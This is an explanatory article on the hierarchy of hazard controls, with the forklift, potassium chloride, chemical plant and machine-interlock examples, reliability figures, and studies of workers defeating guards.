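# The hierarchy of hazard controls and why warnings rank below design changes

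## What the hierarchy of controls is and where it came from

The hierarchy of controls ranks ways to protect people from danger at work. Removing the danger comes first, followed by replacing it with something milder and then blocking it off. Rules, training and warnings rank below all of these, and protective gear such as gloves and hard hats comes last. Government safety agencies in the United States and Britain recommend the ranking, which is usually shown as an inverted pyramid with the preferred measures at the top.

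### Terms and levels

A hazard is anything that makes a given harm possible, such as an unguarded blade. In the Safety Institute of Australia's *Control* (2012), the safety lecturer Leo Ruschena's quick test for a hazard is whether removing it would also remove the risk. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Exposure is a person's contact with the hazard, which varies in length, frequency and intensity. A saw in a locked cupboard is still a hazard, but the risk is low because hardly anyone is exposed to it.

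A control is a deliberate measure that removes a hazard, keeps it from causing harm or lessens the harm. This is a working definition, since Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2026) found no agreed definition in their systematic literature review, *What is a safety ‘control’?* The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, quoted in the review, divides controls into barriers, which are reliable enough to serve as the main protection, and safeguards, which only support the barriers. Warning signs, procedures and training are safeguards.

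The best-known version of the ranking comes from NIOSH, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* has five levels:

1. **Elimination** removes the hazard altogether, for instance by changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical. No exposure can then occur.
2. **Substitution** replaces the hazard with something less dangerous that does the same job, such as plant-based printing ink in place of solvent-based ink. The replacement may carry risks of its own, so NIOSH advises comparing the two first.
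3. **Engineering controls** leave the hazard in place and put a physical or technical barrier in its way, such as a machine guard or a ventilation hood. The best ones are part of the original equipment, ask little of the user and resist tampering.
4. **Administrative controls** change how people work, through training, job rotation, rest breaks, slower production lines or limits on who may enter an area.
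5. **Personal protective equipment (PPE)** is gear that the person at risk wears, such as safety glasses or a respirator.

The first three levels are all design changes: somebody alters the equipment or the work itself.

### One hazard at every level

*Identifying Hazard Control Options*, a worksheet from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), applies every level of the hierarchy to one case. A driver-operated forklift has struck a pedestrian in a warehouse where there had already been incidents and near misses. For each level, the worksheet lists possible controls and the new hazards they might create.

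| Level | Some of the controls | New hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Lay out storage so that intersections have no blind spots; move goods by conveyor or automatic guided vehicle; keep other departments from walking through | People may have to cross other hazardous areas to take inventory |
| Substitution | Use walk-beside forklifts or hand trucks | Muscle strain |
| Engineering controls | Separate aisles and barriers for pedestrians; mirrors and motion detectors at blind corners; a limit on truck speed | Ladder work to clean the mirrors; exertion from trying to meet quotas with slower equipment |
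| Administrative controls: warnings | Warning lights and backup alarms; sensors on trucks or pedestrians | More noise; alarm fatigue; no help to people with impaired hearing or sight |
| Administrative controls: procedures and training | Yearly refresher training; no truck movements in the 15 minutes before a shift starts, lunch begins or a shift ends | Drivers who rush because they have less time; harder communication at a safe distance |
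| PPE | High-visibility vests | Machinery can catch a loose vest |

Every level has an entry in the last column, including the top one. Even a highly ranked control can have side effects, so anyone choosing between two levels has to weigh what each one adds. The entries for warnings differ from the others, such as muscle strain and ladder work, which are new dangers. Alarm fatigue and impaired hearing are reasons the alarm may fail at the job OSHA proposes it for.

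The sorting in this example is looser than it looks. It lists keeping other departments out of the warehouse as elimination, but this is a rule that works only while people obey it. It lists mirrors as engineering controls, but an earlier page of the same OSHA document lists them as warnings, along with signs, horns and computer messages. The vest is also unusual PPE, because it protects its wearer only if a driver notices it, whereas a hard hat absorbs a blow. Classifying a control requires asking what must happen for it to protect anyone.

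The lower a control ranks in the hierarchy, the more its protection depends on what people do each time. If a conveyor has replaced the truck, the truck can't hit a pedestrian who is tired, new to the job or looking at a phone. A barrier protects the same pedestrian for as long as it stands. A backup alarm helps only if the pedestrian hears it, understands it and steps aside each time it sounds. A vest helps only if the worker puts it on every shift and the driver sees it. NIOSH similarly says that the top three levels work "without significant human interaction", while the bottom two take constant effort from workers and supervisors. Jensen (2007), in *Risk Reduction Strategies*, built a shorter hierarchy on this one idea: eliminate the hazard, then design controls that need minimal human effort, and only then count on effort and behavior.

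### Origins

Hazard controls are much older than any ranking of them. Georgius Agricola wrote about ventilation machines for mines in 1556, and Britain's Factory and Workshop Act of 1878 required guards on machinery. The idea that designers should act first, so that workers don't have to, came later. Galley's *What is the Hierarchy of Controls?* traces this idea to Carl Hansen, who proposed in 1915 that engineers take responsibility for the hazards their machines create. But in 1931 Herbert Heinrich concluded from some 75,000 accident reports that the unsafe acts of careless people caused most accidents, and for a long time this turned attention to correcting the worker instead.

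The earliest ranking with a firm date comes from the National Safety Council, an American safety organization. Raheemy and colleagues report that the third edition of its *Accident Prevention Manual*, published in 1955, listed three steps in an "order of effectiveness and preference". The first step was to eliminate the hazard from the machine, the method, the material or the structure of the plant. If that was not feasible, the second was to guard the hazard or minimize it at its source. If neither was possible, the third was to protect the operator with personal protective equipment (PPE). The list had no separate step for rules, training or warnings.

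The Texas Department of Insurance's *Reducing hazards with the Hierarchy of Controls* gives a date of 1950, but it cites no source and wrongly describes NIOSH as a branch of OSHA. The year 1955 is the better choice because it belongs to a particular edition with known wording. That edition may not contain the first ranking, since a survey of safety hierarchies that Raheemy and colleagues cite covers publications from 1952 onward.

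Ruschena also traces the hierarchy to the National Safety Council in the 1950s, but says that early versions lacked elimination, which the 1955 text clearly includes. Perhaps two traditions developed side by side. Ruschena's example is a 1976 list focused heavily on industrial hygiene, the field concerned with dust, fumes and noise. The list starts with substitution, continues with enclosure, wet methods to control dust, and ventilation, and ranks PPE seventh of ten, ahead of housekeeping, medical controls and training. The five levels familiar today became prominent only in 2007, with a NIOSH program called Prevention through Design.

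William Haddon, a physician who led the US highway safety agency and later the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supplied something the early lists did not have: a theory of how injury happens. Haddon had a forerunner in Hugh De Haven, who according to *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* was the first to treat injury quantitatively as an exchange of energy, in 1942. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, explain Haddon's version. Energy reaches the body as motion, heat, chemical action, electricity or ionizing radiation, and it does damage when it arrives in amounts or at rates that the body cannot withstand. Prevention then means interrupting the transfer somewhere along its path. Haddon's 1973 paper named ten places to do so. For the forklift, whose energy is mostly its motion, they might look like this:

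1. Keep the energy from building up at all (store the goods where nobody has to drive them).
2. Reduce the amount (a lighter, slower truck).
3. Prevent its release (a brake that holds a parked truck).
4. Change the rate or the spread of the release (a raised load that can only come down slowly).
5. Separate the energy from people in space or time (a pedestrian aisle, or inventory only while the trucks stand still).
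6. Put a material barrier between them (a steel rail).
7. Change the surface that makes contact (padding on the truck's corners).
8. Strengthen whatever the energy may hit (sturdier posts on the shelving).
9. Detect the damage fast and stop it from getting worse (first aid).
10. Repair and rehabilitate.

The abstract of *Energy damage and ten countermeasures strategies* describes its strategies as standing "in logical sequence". The sequence follows the energy from its source to the injured person and beyond, and does not rank the strategies by reliability. A steel rail and a rule about when to take inventory can both keep trucks and people apart, but the rule needs far more cooperation. Haddon could not have originated the hierarchy, since the 1955 manual came eighteen years before his paper. His energy view still helps explain where warnings rank, because a sign leaves the energy unchanged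 and can only prompt a person to do something about it. When Jensen matched later strategies to Haddon's ten, the one that includes alarms, signs and training had no counterpart among them.

Runyan and Baker observe that most of the ten strategies favor passive protection, which works without any action by the person it protects. In the standard example, car safety, an airbag inflates by itself, while a seat belt works only if someone buckles it, and American campaigns for voluntary belt use in the 1970s mostly failed. Ruschena also uses this example, but concludes that the two kinds of protection together do better than either alone. By a 2008 count, airbags had killed 169 children in the United States since 1992. Australia had no reports of a passenger airbag injuring or killing a child. Its airbags fired less forcefully and were meant to work together with belts, which more than 97% of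 drivers wore after years of advertising, education and police enforcement.

### Different versions of the ranking

The hierarchy of controls has many versions. An older edition of NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* called its diagram "one representation", and Johnson (2024), in *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool*, treats the NIOSH pyramid as one version of a flexible idea. Raheemy and colleagues cite a survey that found 21 versions and concluded that they rest mainly on professional consensus. Four of these versions are enough to show how the ranking of warnings varies.

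| Version | Order, from most to least preferred | Place of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| NIOSH and OSHA | Elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls, PPE | Within administrative controls (OSHA) |
| ANSI Z10 | Elimination, substitution, engineering controls, warnings, administrative controls, PPE | A level of their own, fourth of six |
| Machine safety | Inherently safe design, engineering controls, information for use, administrative controls, PPE | Within information for use, third of five |
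| Product safety | Design, guard, warn | Last of three |

Z10 is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) standard for managing safety at work. It counts gas detectors and alarms as "warnings", along with signs. This may be why it ranks warnings above procedures, because a detector sounds when there is gas, whereas a worker has to remember a procedure unprompted. The distinction is easily lost in use. For example, the University of Notre Dame's *Hierarchy of Controls* is labeled Z10 but combines warnings and administrative controls back into one level.

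The machine-safety order in *Understanding the Hierarchy of Controls* (2011) suits a machine that passes from a builder to an employer. The builder can design and guard the machine and write its manual, and the employer then adds procedures and PPE. The product-safety sequence stops at "warn" for a similar reason. The maker of a lawn mower cannot train its buyers, supervise them or set their hours, so once the design is final, it can only warn them. All four versions rank warnings below everything that can be built into the thing itself, and they differ only on whether a warning is better than a rule.

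### Why PPE comes last, and why software has little of it

PPE ranks last in the three workplace versions. It acts only after the hazard has reached the person, and it fails if it is the wrong size, its filter is worn out or the wearer forgets to use it. *PPE and the Hierarchy of Controls*, from the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP), notes that respirators can also reduce physical and visual acuity and increase anxiety. According to the article, companies commonly hand out PPE as a stopgap and then never look for a permanent fix.

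Personal protective equipment (PPE) can work well even though it ranks last in the hierarchy. Galley's example is the oven mitt, which no cook would trade for a kitchen without hot pans. This is a fair objection to the label "least effective", though the mitt is a favorable case because a cook who forgets it finds out at once, while a worker who skips ear protection may notice nothing for years. Jensen, in *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*, doubts that the bottom levels have any fixed order. A sign requiring hearing protection in a noisy room protects nobody unless the equipment is at hand, people know how to wear it and someone enforces the rule. Jensen therefore gives warnings, training and PPE equal priority.

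Software has little that corresponds to PPE, because the harm usually falls on data, money or a running service rather than on a person who could wear protection. The closest equivalents fit other categories. Backups resemble Haddon's last two strategies, since they limit and repair damage after the event. In a 2007 article, Jensen classes a surgeon's mask as a barrier at the source of the hazard, not as PPE, because it protects the patient from the surgeon. A sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and network connections a program can reach, confines the program in the same way, so it is an engineering control. Without PPE, warnings and rules rank lowest in software.

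## Elimination and substitution

Elimination and substitution mostly avoid the upkeep that barriers need, even barriers that work without any action by the people they protect. *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, compares a village on high ground, which stays dry when the river rises, with one behind a dike, which stays dry only as long as somebody inspects and repairs the dike. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz makes the same point about fire in *Inherently Safer Plants*. A water spray helps only if someone or something turns it on and the valves open. Fire insulation doesn't need to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. If the plant uses a material that cannot burn, it doesn't need to rely on either protection for that material.

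*The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)*, by the software consultant Hillel Wayne, offers the rule of thumb that substitutions, unlike engineering controls, cannot fail. As a junior developer, Wayne typed a command into the wrong window and destroyed a company's live database. An engineering control, such as a permission setting that forbids deletion, would have prevented this if someone had configured it correctly. With a substitution, such as connecting the window only to a copy of the database, the same command would have destroyed only the copy. Wayne calls the rule imperfect, and hospitals provide an example of a substitution that can be undone.

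### Why the design stage is the best time

NIOSH notes that elimination and substitution may be the simplest and cheapest options while a process is still in development. An engineer can easily delete a storage tank from a drawing, but once the plant is running, pipes, supply contracts and working habits depend on the tank. For consumer products, the equivalent late fix is a recall, which Laughery and Wogalter, in *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*, consider a poor replacement for analyzing hazards before the product goes on sale.

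People also stop asking whether a hazard has to be there. Safety+Health's *The Hierarchy of Controls* gives the example of a chemical worker who gets splashed while taking a sample. The investigators look into training, protective gear and the sampling station, but nobody asks whether the worker needed to take the sample. Dennis Hendershot, a process safety specialist interviewed for the article, suggests that the plant might take it at another point, where the chemical is more dilute. So some of these options are still available once a plant is running, if someone looks for them.

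### Inherently safer design

Kletz turned this thinking into a method for the chemical industry. In 1974 a plant at Flixborough, England, leaked hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, and the vapor exploded. Plants of this type held large amounts of such liquids because each pass through the reactor converted only a little of the raw material, and the rest had to go through again. In a 1977 lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", Kletz, then at the British chemical company ICI, argued that designers should ask whether they needed such quantities before adding equipment to control them. In 1984 toxic methyl isocyanate escaped from a plant at Bhopal, India. Kletz called this intermediate product "convenient but not essential to store", and many companies drastically cut their own stocks after the accident.

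Hendershot's overview for AIChE (2012) sorts inherently safer design into four moves:

1. Minimize: keep less of the hazardous material. A long, thin tube can sometimes replace a large reaction vessel. By one estimate that Kletz cites, a pipe 5 centimeters wide could in theory carry 20,000 tonnes a year. If it breaks, the leak can be no faster than the narrow pipe allows, and closing a valve stops it.
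2. Substitute: use a less hazardous material or reaction. Waterworks can adjust the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide in place of sulfuric acid. Nobody can overdose the water, because the excess gas doesn't dissolve.
3. Moderate: use the material in a milder form or under milder conditions. Ammonia diluted with water to 19% does not boil into a large toxic cloud when it leaks, as NSPE, the US National Society of Professional Engineers, explains.
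4. Simplify: remove complexity that gives people and equipment more chances to fail. Kletz describes two valves on different floors that took two workers to operate. Moving one valve next to the other removed the chance of a misunderstanding between them.

Minimizing and moderating leave some of the hazard in place, so they are closer to substitution than to elimination. All four methods share a strength: nobody can defeat the protection without changing the process itself. For example, an operator can silence an alarm, but replacing a tank with a narrow pipe limits the amount of liquid present whatever the operator does.

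Inherently safer designs have spread slowly. Kletz's example, from around 1990, is Higee, a compact rotating machine that could halve the cost of distillation equipment and would hold far less liquid. Few companies bought it. Plant managers distrusted rotating machinery, even though Higee ran at the speed of an ordinary centrifuge. Distillation equipment was also a small part of a project's total cost, so project engineers saw little reason to risk delays with something new. The benefit would have come over many projects, but companies organized by business unit often had no central department to pay for the first trial. The design stage is technically the best time to remove a hazard, but using an untried machine is also riskiest for a single project at that stage.

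### Potassium chloride on hospital wards

Hospitals give potassium chloride to patients whose blood potassium has fallen dangerously low. It can save a life when diluted and given slowly, but injecting it undiluted can stop the heart within seconds. For decades many wards kept the concentrate in small ampoules beside other common injections, and staff had to dilute it themselves.

The Australian Council for Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Intravenous Potassium Chloride can be fatal if given inappropriately* (2003) describes three kinds of error. In the simplest, a nurse picks up potassium chloride in place of a similar ampoule, such as the salt water used to flush a drip line. In another, the nurse means to pick up furosemide, a drug that makes the body shed water, but takes potassium chloride because patients so often get the two together. The third is a mistake in dilution, as when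 somebody added two ampoules to a running drip without mixing and the patient's heart stopped. The Council traced all three kinds of error to wards keeping the ampoules in stock.

American regulators first tried a warning. In 1991, after 40 to 50 deaths, the Food and Drug Administration required black caps and new labels on potassium chloride vials. *Keep close tabs on your KCl* (1998) still put the toll at five to ten deaths a year. Of 23 incidents reported to a national program, 20 involved mistaking potassium chloride for another drug. In one of them, somebody had already taken the caps off both vials, so their color could not have helped. These figures show that the mix-ups continued, but they can't show whether the black caps saved anyone.

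Some hospitals had already gone further. *Fatal Potassium Error* (Brauer and Rendell-Baker, 1987) describes how Loma Linda University in California responded to a patient's death. The staff looked for any situation in which someone would need the concentrate immediately and found none. They moved every vial to the pharmacy, which was open 24 hours a day and could send up diluted solution on request. They also applied moderation in the operating rooms by replacing the strong epinephrine with a solution one-tenth as concentrated.

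National bodies later took up the same idea. In July 2002 Britain's National Patient Safety Agency told hospitals to restrict the concentrate to intensive care and similar areas, and to use ready-diluted solutions elsewhere. Areas that kept it had to lock it up, record each use and get a second signature. Australia issued its alert in October 2003, with premixed solutions to replace the concentrate on ordinary wards.

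The British alert combined removal with rules, and an audit soon afterward checked compliance with both. Lankshear, Sheldon and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluation of the implementation of the alert*, inspected 207 clinical areas run by 20 hospital trusts, the public bodies that operate British hospitals. They report 98% compliance with removal and 90% with record-keeping, but both percentages use all 207 areas as the base. Counting only the areas where each requirement applied is more informative.

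| Requirement | Where it applied | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Keep no concentrate | 125 areas without permission to stock it | Concentrate in 5 areas (4%), only one of them a general ward |
| Record and countersign each use | 87 areas that held it | Errors in roughly one area in five |

The comparison is a little unfair to the rules, since a register with many entries has more chances to contain an error than a cupboard has to contain an ampoule. But that difference matters in practice, because staff have to get every entry right, whereas they don't have to do anything once the ampoules are gone. Only 30% of the junior doctors interviewed knew about the alert, compared with 78% of the nurses. On a ward without ampoules, a doctor who doesn't know about the alert still can't pick one up by mistake.

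The audit is limited because the hospitals had about six weeks' notice, the inspections began a week after the deadline, and 19 of the 20 trusts had taken some steps before the alert. The inspectors also measured storage and records, not injuries. Evidence on deaths is thinner. *Asking These Questions Can Save a Life!*, from the hospital supplier Health Care Logistics, relays a 2021 report by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices of the first accidental American death from direct injection in 14 years. That is a steep fall from five to ten deaths a year in the 1990s, but the figures come from different sources and depend on what hospitals chose to report. Labels, training and premixed solutions also changed over the same period, so removal may not account for the whole decline.

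### When the hazard moves or comes back

The patient in the 2021 case died in a hospital that kept the concentrate only in its pharmacy. During a resuscitation in intensive care, a pharmacist asked for a vial, a colleague delivered it to the room, and someone injected it undiluted. The hospital had taken the drug off its wards but had not eliminated the hazard, because staff could still get a vial from the pharmacy.

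Moving a hazard to a pharmacy puts it among specialists, who can check each other's work, but a single error there can reach several patients. In August 2026, a pharmacy technician at a Nashville hospital took potassium phosphate, another concentrate covered by the Australian alert, instead of the anesthetic mepivacaine. Both were clear liquids in small vials, with white labels, black lettering and yellow rectangles, according to the state investigation described by WPLN, a Nashville public radio station. The next day, four joint replacement patients received the wrong drug. One was left paralyzed and the other three were also harmed, according to MedCity News' *4 Patients Injured After Drug Mix-Up at Ascension Hospital in Nashville* (2026). The investigators concluded that the hospital had missed several chances to catch the mistake. Nothing in these accounts suggests that an earlier removal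 of concentrates from the wards caused the mistake, but it was the same look-alike error, made in the pharmacy instead of on a ward.

Removed stock can also return to wards. One pharmacist told Lankshear and colleagues that some premixed bags had taken three months to arrive, and warned that without a steady supply "people will go back". Most trusts also still let ordinary wards obtain the concentrate for a named patient. Wayne's rule fails here because a ward can always reorder an ampoule, whereas a chemical plant redesigned to run without a solvent has no use for it. Keeping the concentrate away takes a purchasing rule and occasional inspections, so part of the protection still depends on administrative controls that the nurse doesn't see.

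### Hazards that come with the substitute

The premixed solutions also carried risks. Some British hospitals began using unfamiliar strong versions, including one with 50 millimoles of potassium in 50 milliliters, the same concentration as the 10-millimole, 10-milliliter ampoules named in the Australian alert. One pharmacist reported that a senior doctor had injected a strong premixed solution directly into a vein. More recently, ECRI, an American patient safety organization, warned that outer wrappers for one premixed product might contain bags of solution four times as concentrated as the label stated.

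Changing the carrier that gets hairspray out of the can may also change who is harmed. A flammable carrier can burn the user. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) avoided this problem but damaged the ozone layer, and the United States and some other countries banned them. Laughery and Wogalter point out that the ban reduced a hazard to society but increased the hazard to users. They also describe a hypothetical carrier that doesn't burn but is extremely toxic to the eyes. The hierarchy of controls cannot settle such choices, because each option counts as a substitution. Comparing the options also requires considering who would suffer each harm.

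Hendershot holds that a process can be inherently safer only with respect to particular hazards. Higee, for example, has more moving parts than the equipment it replaces, but Kletz still expected it to be much safer overall.

### Essential and inessential hazards

Some hazards can't be eliminated because they are what makes a thing useful. Gasoline, for example, would be worthless as fuel if it didn't burn. Wayne's test is to ask whether the job can be done without the dangerous thing. If not, the hazard is essential and needs other controls. An inessential hazard can be eliminated, as when people protected their computers by uninstalling Adobe Flash, once a major source of security holes.

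The test works best on a narrow question. Gasoline has to be flammable, but a refinery may not need to store so much of it. Kletz's original article called for designers to make a small stock one of their aims, but expressly did not call for a ban on large stocks. Wayne's company needed its live database, but a developer looking for a bug did not need the power to delete the database. The same test applies to the powers people give an AI agent.

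Whether a hospital can eliminate a hazard also depends on how the hospital operates, and it may call a hazard essential only because it has not yet arranged to do without it. Heart surgeons need concentrated potassium quickly, which is why Britain did not ban it outright. Loma Linda could remove it even from its operating rooms because its pharmacy never closed, while none of the 20 British trusts had a pharmacy open all night. Among large British trusts, the number of areas allowed to keep the concentrate ranged from 5 to 27. Differences in their patients may explain some of this range, but Lankshear and colleagues suspected that some trusts could have removed it from more areas.

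Some car seats recline nearly flat so that a tired driver can rest, but reclining one in a moving car takes the shoulder belt off the passenger's chest. Manufacturers could limit the angle, but they believe customers want the feature, so they keep it and print a warning in the manual. Laughery and Wogalter observe that the driver needs the flat seat only when the car is parked. The seat can therefore still recline nearly flat, as long as something physically prevents the car from moving while the seat is down.

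## Guards and interlocks

An interlock is a device or program that makes an action impossible until a stated condition holds. For example, an interlock can let a car seat recline only while the car cannot move. Interlocks and fixed guards are both engineering controls. A fixed guard, such as a bolted steel cover, is enough for moving parts that nobody has to touch. But people have to reach into many machines to load material, clear a jam or change a tool. The guards on these machines have doors, and an interlock cuts the machine's power when a door is open.

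### How a guard interlock works

On a lathe behind a sliding door, the sequence might look like this:

1. **Sensor.** A switch on the frame detects whether the door is closed. In a common design, a metal tongue on the door fits into the switch, and pulling it out forces the electrical contacts apart.
2. **Logic.** A safety relay or a small controller reads the switch and lets the motor run only while the door is closed.
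3. **Power cut-off.** When the door opens, the controller releases the contactors, the heavy switches that feed the motor. The motor loses power, but the spindle may keep turning for several seconds.
4. **Guard lock.** On a machine that coasts like this, a bolt holds the door shut until the spindle has stopped. Without the bolt, a quick operator could reach the spindle while it was still turning.
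5. **Restart condition.** Closing the door only allows the machine to run again. Somebody must also press a start button, so a door that swings shut by itself can't start the lathe while a colleague is working inside.

Someone who opens the door while thinking about lunch still stops the machine. (The design researcher Don Norman's name for a block of this kind is a forcing function.)

Any of these parts can break, so engineers try to design the machine so that likely failures stop it, which they call fail-safe design. Current flows through the door switch only while the door is closed, so a cut wire, a loose plug or a dead power supply has the same effect as an open door, and springs open the contactors. A 2006 report hosted by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, quotes the European Machinery Directive of the time, which required that if a component of an interlocked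 guard was missing or faulty, the machine must not start or its moving parts must stop.

Fail-safe design needs a safe state to fall back on, and cutting the power doesn't always provide one. *Navigating the “Safety Hierarchy”*, from *In Compliance Magazine*, describes the green transformer boxes in American backyards. After small children crawled into boxes that workers had left unlocked, the makers could not add a door switch to cut the power, because opening the door would have blacked out the neighborhood.

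Designers cannot make every failure safe. A contactor's contacts can weld together, for example, and keep the motor running after the controller has switched the contactor off. The usual solution is redundancy, with a second contactor wired in series so that either can cut the power. After each stop, the controller checks that both have opened. If one has not, the controller blocks the next start so that a mechanic can replace the welded contactor before the other one fails.

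Redundancy works only to the extent that the two parts fail independently. Suppose each contactor fails to open once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. But suppose one failure in twenty has a cause that disables both, such as a bad batch or a technician who wires both wrongly. These shared failures alone then occur once in 2,000 times, and the pair fails about six times as often as it would if all failures were independent. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and they reduce it by using parts of different kinds.

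Software is especially prone to common-cause failure, because two computers running the same program will make the same mistake when they receive the same input. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American nuclear industry's trade association, warns that moving a plant's controls from analog to digital equipment can create such failures, even though the digital parts may be individually more reliable (NEI, 2021).

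### Putting numbers on the gap between levels

Engineers compare protections with a short formula:

**harmful events per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand**

A demand is an occasion when the protection has to work. If the ordinary filling control on a tank of flammable liquid fails once a year, the tank overflows once a year without further protection. An automatic shutoff that closes the inlet valve in 99 out of 100 demands has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01, and it reduces overflows to about one a century.

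IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sorts such shutoffs into four bands called safety integrity levels (SIL). Chemical companies also use layer-of-protection analysis, a method for checking whether a plant has enough independent protections. Analysts commonly assume that a person responding to an alarm will fail one time in ten. They assume even this much reliability only if the alarm doesn't depend on the equipment that has just failed and the person has enough time and a clear instruction about what to do.

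| Protection for the tank | Probability of failure on demand | Average time between overflows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 year |
| A person responding to an alarm | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Automatic shutoff, SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 years |
| Automatic shutoff, SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 years |
| Automatic shutoff, SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| Automatic shutoff, SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 years |

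A SIL 2 shutoff is ten to a hundred times as reliable as a person responding to an alarm. The weakest SIL 1 shutoff is hardly more reliable than the person, so an engineering control isn't always much better than a warning. A plant can also use both. If the alarm response has a 0.1 probability of failing when needed and the shutoff has a 0.01 probability, the probability that both fail is 0.001, provided that they don't rely on the same level gauge.

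The table shows how large engineers assume the gap is, but it can't prove that the gap exists. The figure for the person is a round planning number, not a measurement. The figure for the shutoff is usually calculated too, and it depends on maintenance. A shutoff valve may stick open without anyone noticing until the next test. If it sticks once in 50 years on average and a crew tests it every year, a fault goes unnoticed for an average of half a year. The probability of failure on demand is then about 1/50 × 1/2, or 0.01. With a test only every five years, it rises to about 0.05. People still have to test the shutoff, but they can do so once a year at a quiet moment, whereas someone has to respond to the alarm during the emergency.

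The formula suits protections that rarely have to act, but a lathe door may open forty times in a shift. If its interlock fails, somebody will open the door within minutes, so the risk depends far more on how often the interlock fails than on how many more times the door is opened. IEC 61508 therefore rates such devices by dangerous failures per hour. The limit at SIL 2 is one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running.

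### Direct controls

Matthew Hallowell, a construction safety researcher at the University of Colorado, has proposed a test that doesn't need probabilities. Raheemy and colleagues, whose co-authors include Hallowell, quote the definition from 2023. A "direct control" must meet three conditions:

1. It is aimed specifically at a source of high energy.
2. When people install, check and use it properly, it reduces exposure so far that nobody should reasonably expect a serious injury or death.
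3. It still works when someone makes an unintentional error during the job, as long as the error doesn't concern the installation or working of the control itself.

The energy condition comes from research linking the energy in an accident to the severity of the injury. The review gives the threshold as 1,500 joules in one passage and 500 foot-pounds (roughly 680 joules) in another. A direct control can be absolute, like a machine guard that removes all exposure, or mitigating, like an airbag that reduces the blow to a survivable level.

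The third condition, that a control must still work when the worker makes a mistake, separates guards and interlocks from warnings. A warning does not protect a worker who misreads the sign or is looking the other way when the light flashes. The lathe's interlock meets the condition because it was designed to protect a worker who opens the door at the wrong moment.

The test is narrower than the hierarchy, covering only whether an ordinary slip can defeat a control that is already in place. Seat belts and fall protection therefore count as direct controls, even though someone has to buckle the belt and a fall-arrest harness is PPE. Proper use falls under the second condition, so the chance that a driver forgets the belt does not disqualify it. Once buckled, the belt still works after the driver makes a mistake on the road. The test does not cover deliberate acts, and people often defeat guards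 deliberately.

### Why people defeat guards

The best-known study comes from HVBG, the former federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey that asked 940 people connected with metalworking, most of them safety professionals, what share of protective devices had been disabled. The average answer was 37%, which *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) breaks down into 14% permanently disabled and 23% temporarily disabled. Nobody counted the devices, so the 37% is an informed guess, and the safety engineers employed by the companies gave a lower figure, just under a third.

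Inspectors also examined 202 actual cases of defeated interlocks. People had bridged the switches, removed them, or left a spare metal tongue in the slot so that the switch always registered a closed door. A spare tongue also defeats redundancy, because every channel behind the switch receives the same false signal. Defeating an interlock took about 12 minutes on average. Most of the machines were fairly modern, with 58% dating from 1995 or later. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to defeat the interlock.

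People disabled guards mostly for practical reasons. When the inspectors asked operators what they gained, the most common answer was faster work, and many wanted to see the workpiece, which the guard hid. About 30 to 40% of the machines with a guard disabled for setup or automatic running had no safe way to do the job with the guard working. Almost 60% of the companies tolerated the practice. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. The researchers' explanation is that after many days without an accident, operators conclude that the missing guard doesn't matter.

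The most worrying result is that when a guard had been disabled for a particular task, such as setup, it stayed disabled for automatic running in 69% of cases, although 90% of the bypasses were quick to undo. Chainsaws had the same problem. When the tip of a running saw hits something hard, the saw can kick back into the user's face or neck, so manufacturers fitted a guard over the tip. Some cuts were impossible with the guard on. According to a lawyer who helped defend the guards in the 1980s and describes them in In Compliance Magazine, many users took the guard off for such a cut and did not bother to put it back, which left the saw unguarded for cuts that didn't require removal. Manufacturers had alternatives that stayed in place during every cut, including a chain less likely to cause kickback and a device that stops the chain if the saw kicks back.

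A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), had similar results. Its 839 respondents estimated that 27% of machines had a defeated safeguard, 10% permanently. In wood and metal companies the estimate was almost 40%. It is hard to tell whether defeating has become rarer since 2006, because the older figures are for devices and the newer ones are for machines, which can have several devices each. Most respondents believed that it had become rarer over the previous ten years.

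If each interlock in a group fails once in 1,000 demands, but somebody has permanently disabled one in ten of them, the average probability of failure across the group is about 0.1. That is the same as the conventional figure for a person responding to an alarm. Better electronics would barely improve it, because nearly all the failures come from the disabled ones. The true result may be worse, since people disable guards on the machines they most often need to reach into.

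Making a guard harder to remove therefore solves only part of the problem. In the newer survey, 45% of respondents thought that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, against 15% for devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches through a beam. DGUV attributes the difference to people finding these devices less of a hindrance. Respondents most often said that people defeat safeguards for troubleshooting, followed by setup and repair, all jobs in which someone needs to watch the machine move. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, which builds on the international standard for guard interlocks, recommends giving workers a special operating mode for such jobs. For instance, the machine might run slowly with the door open, but only while the worker holds down a button, which would give workers less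 reason to defeat the interlock.

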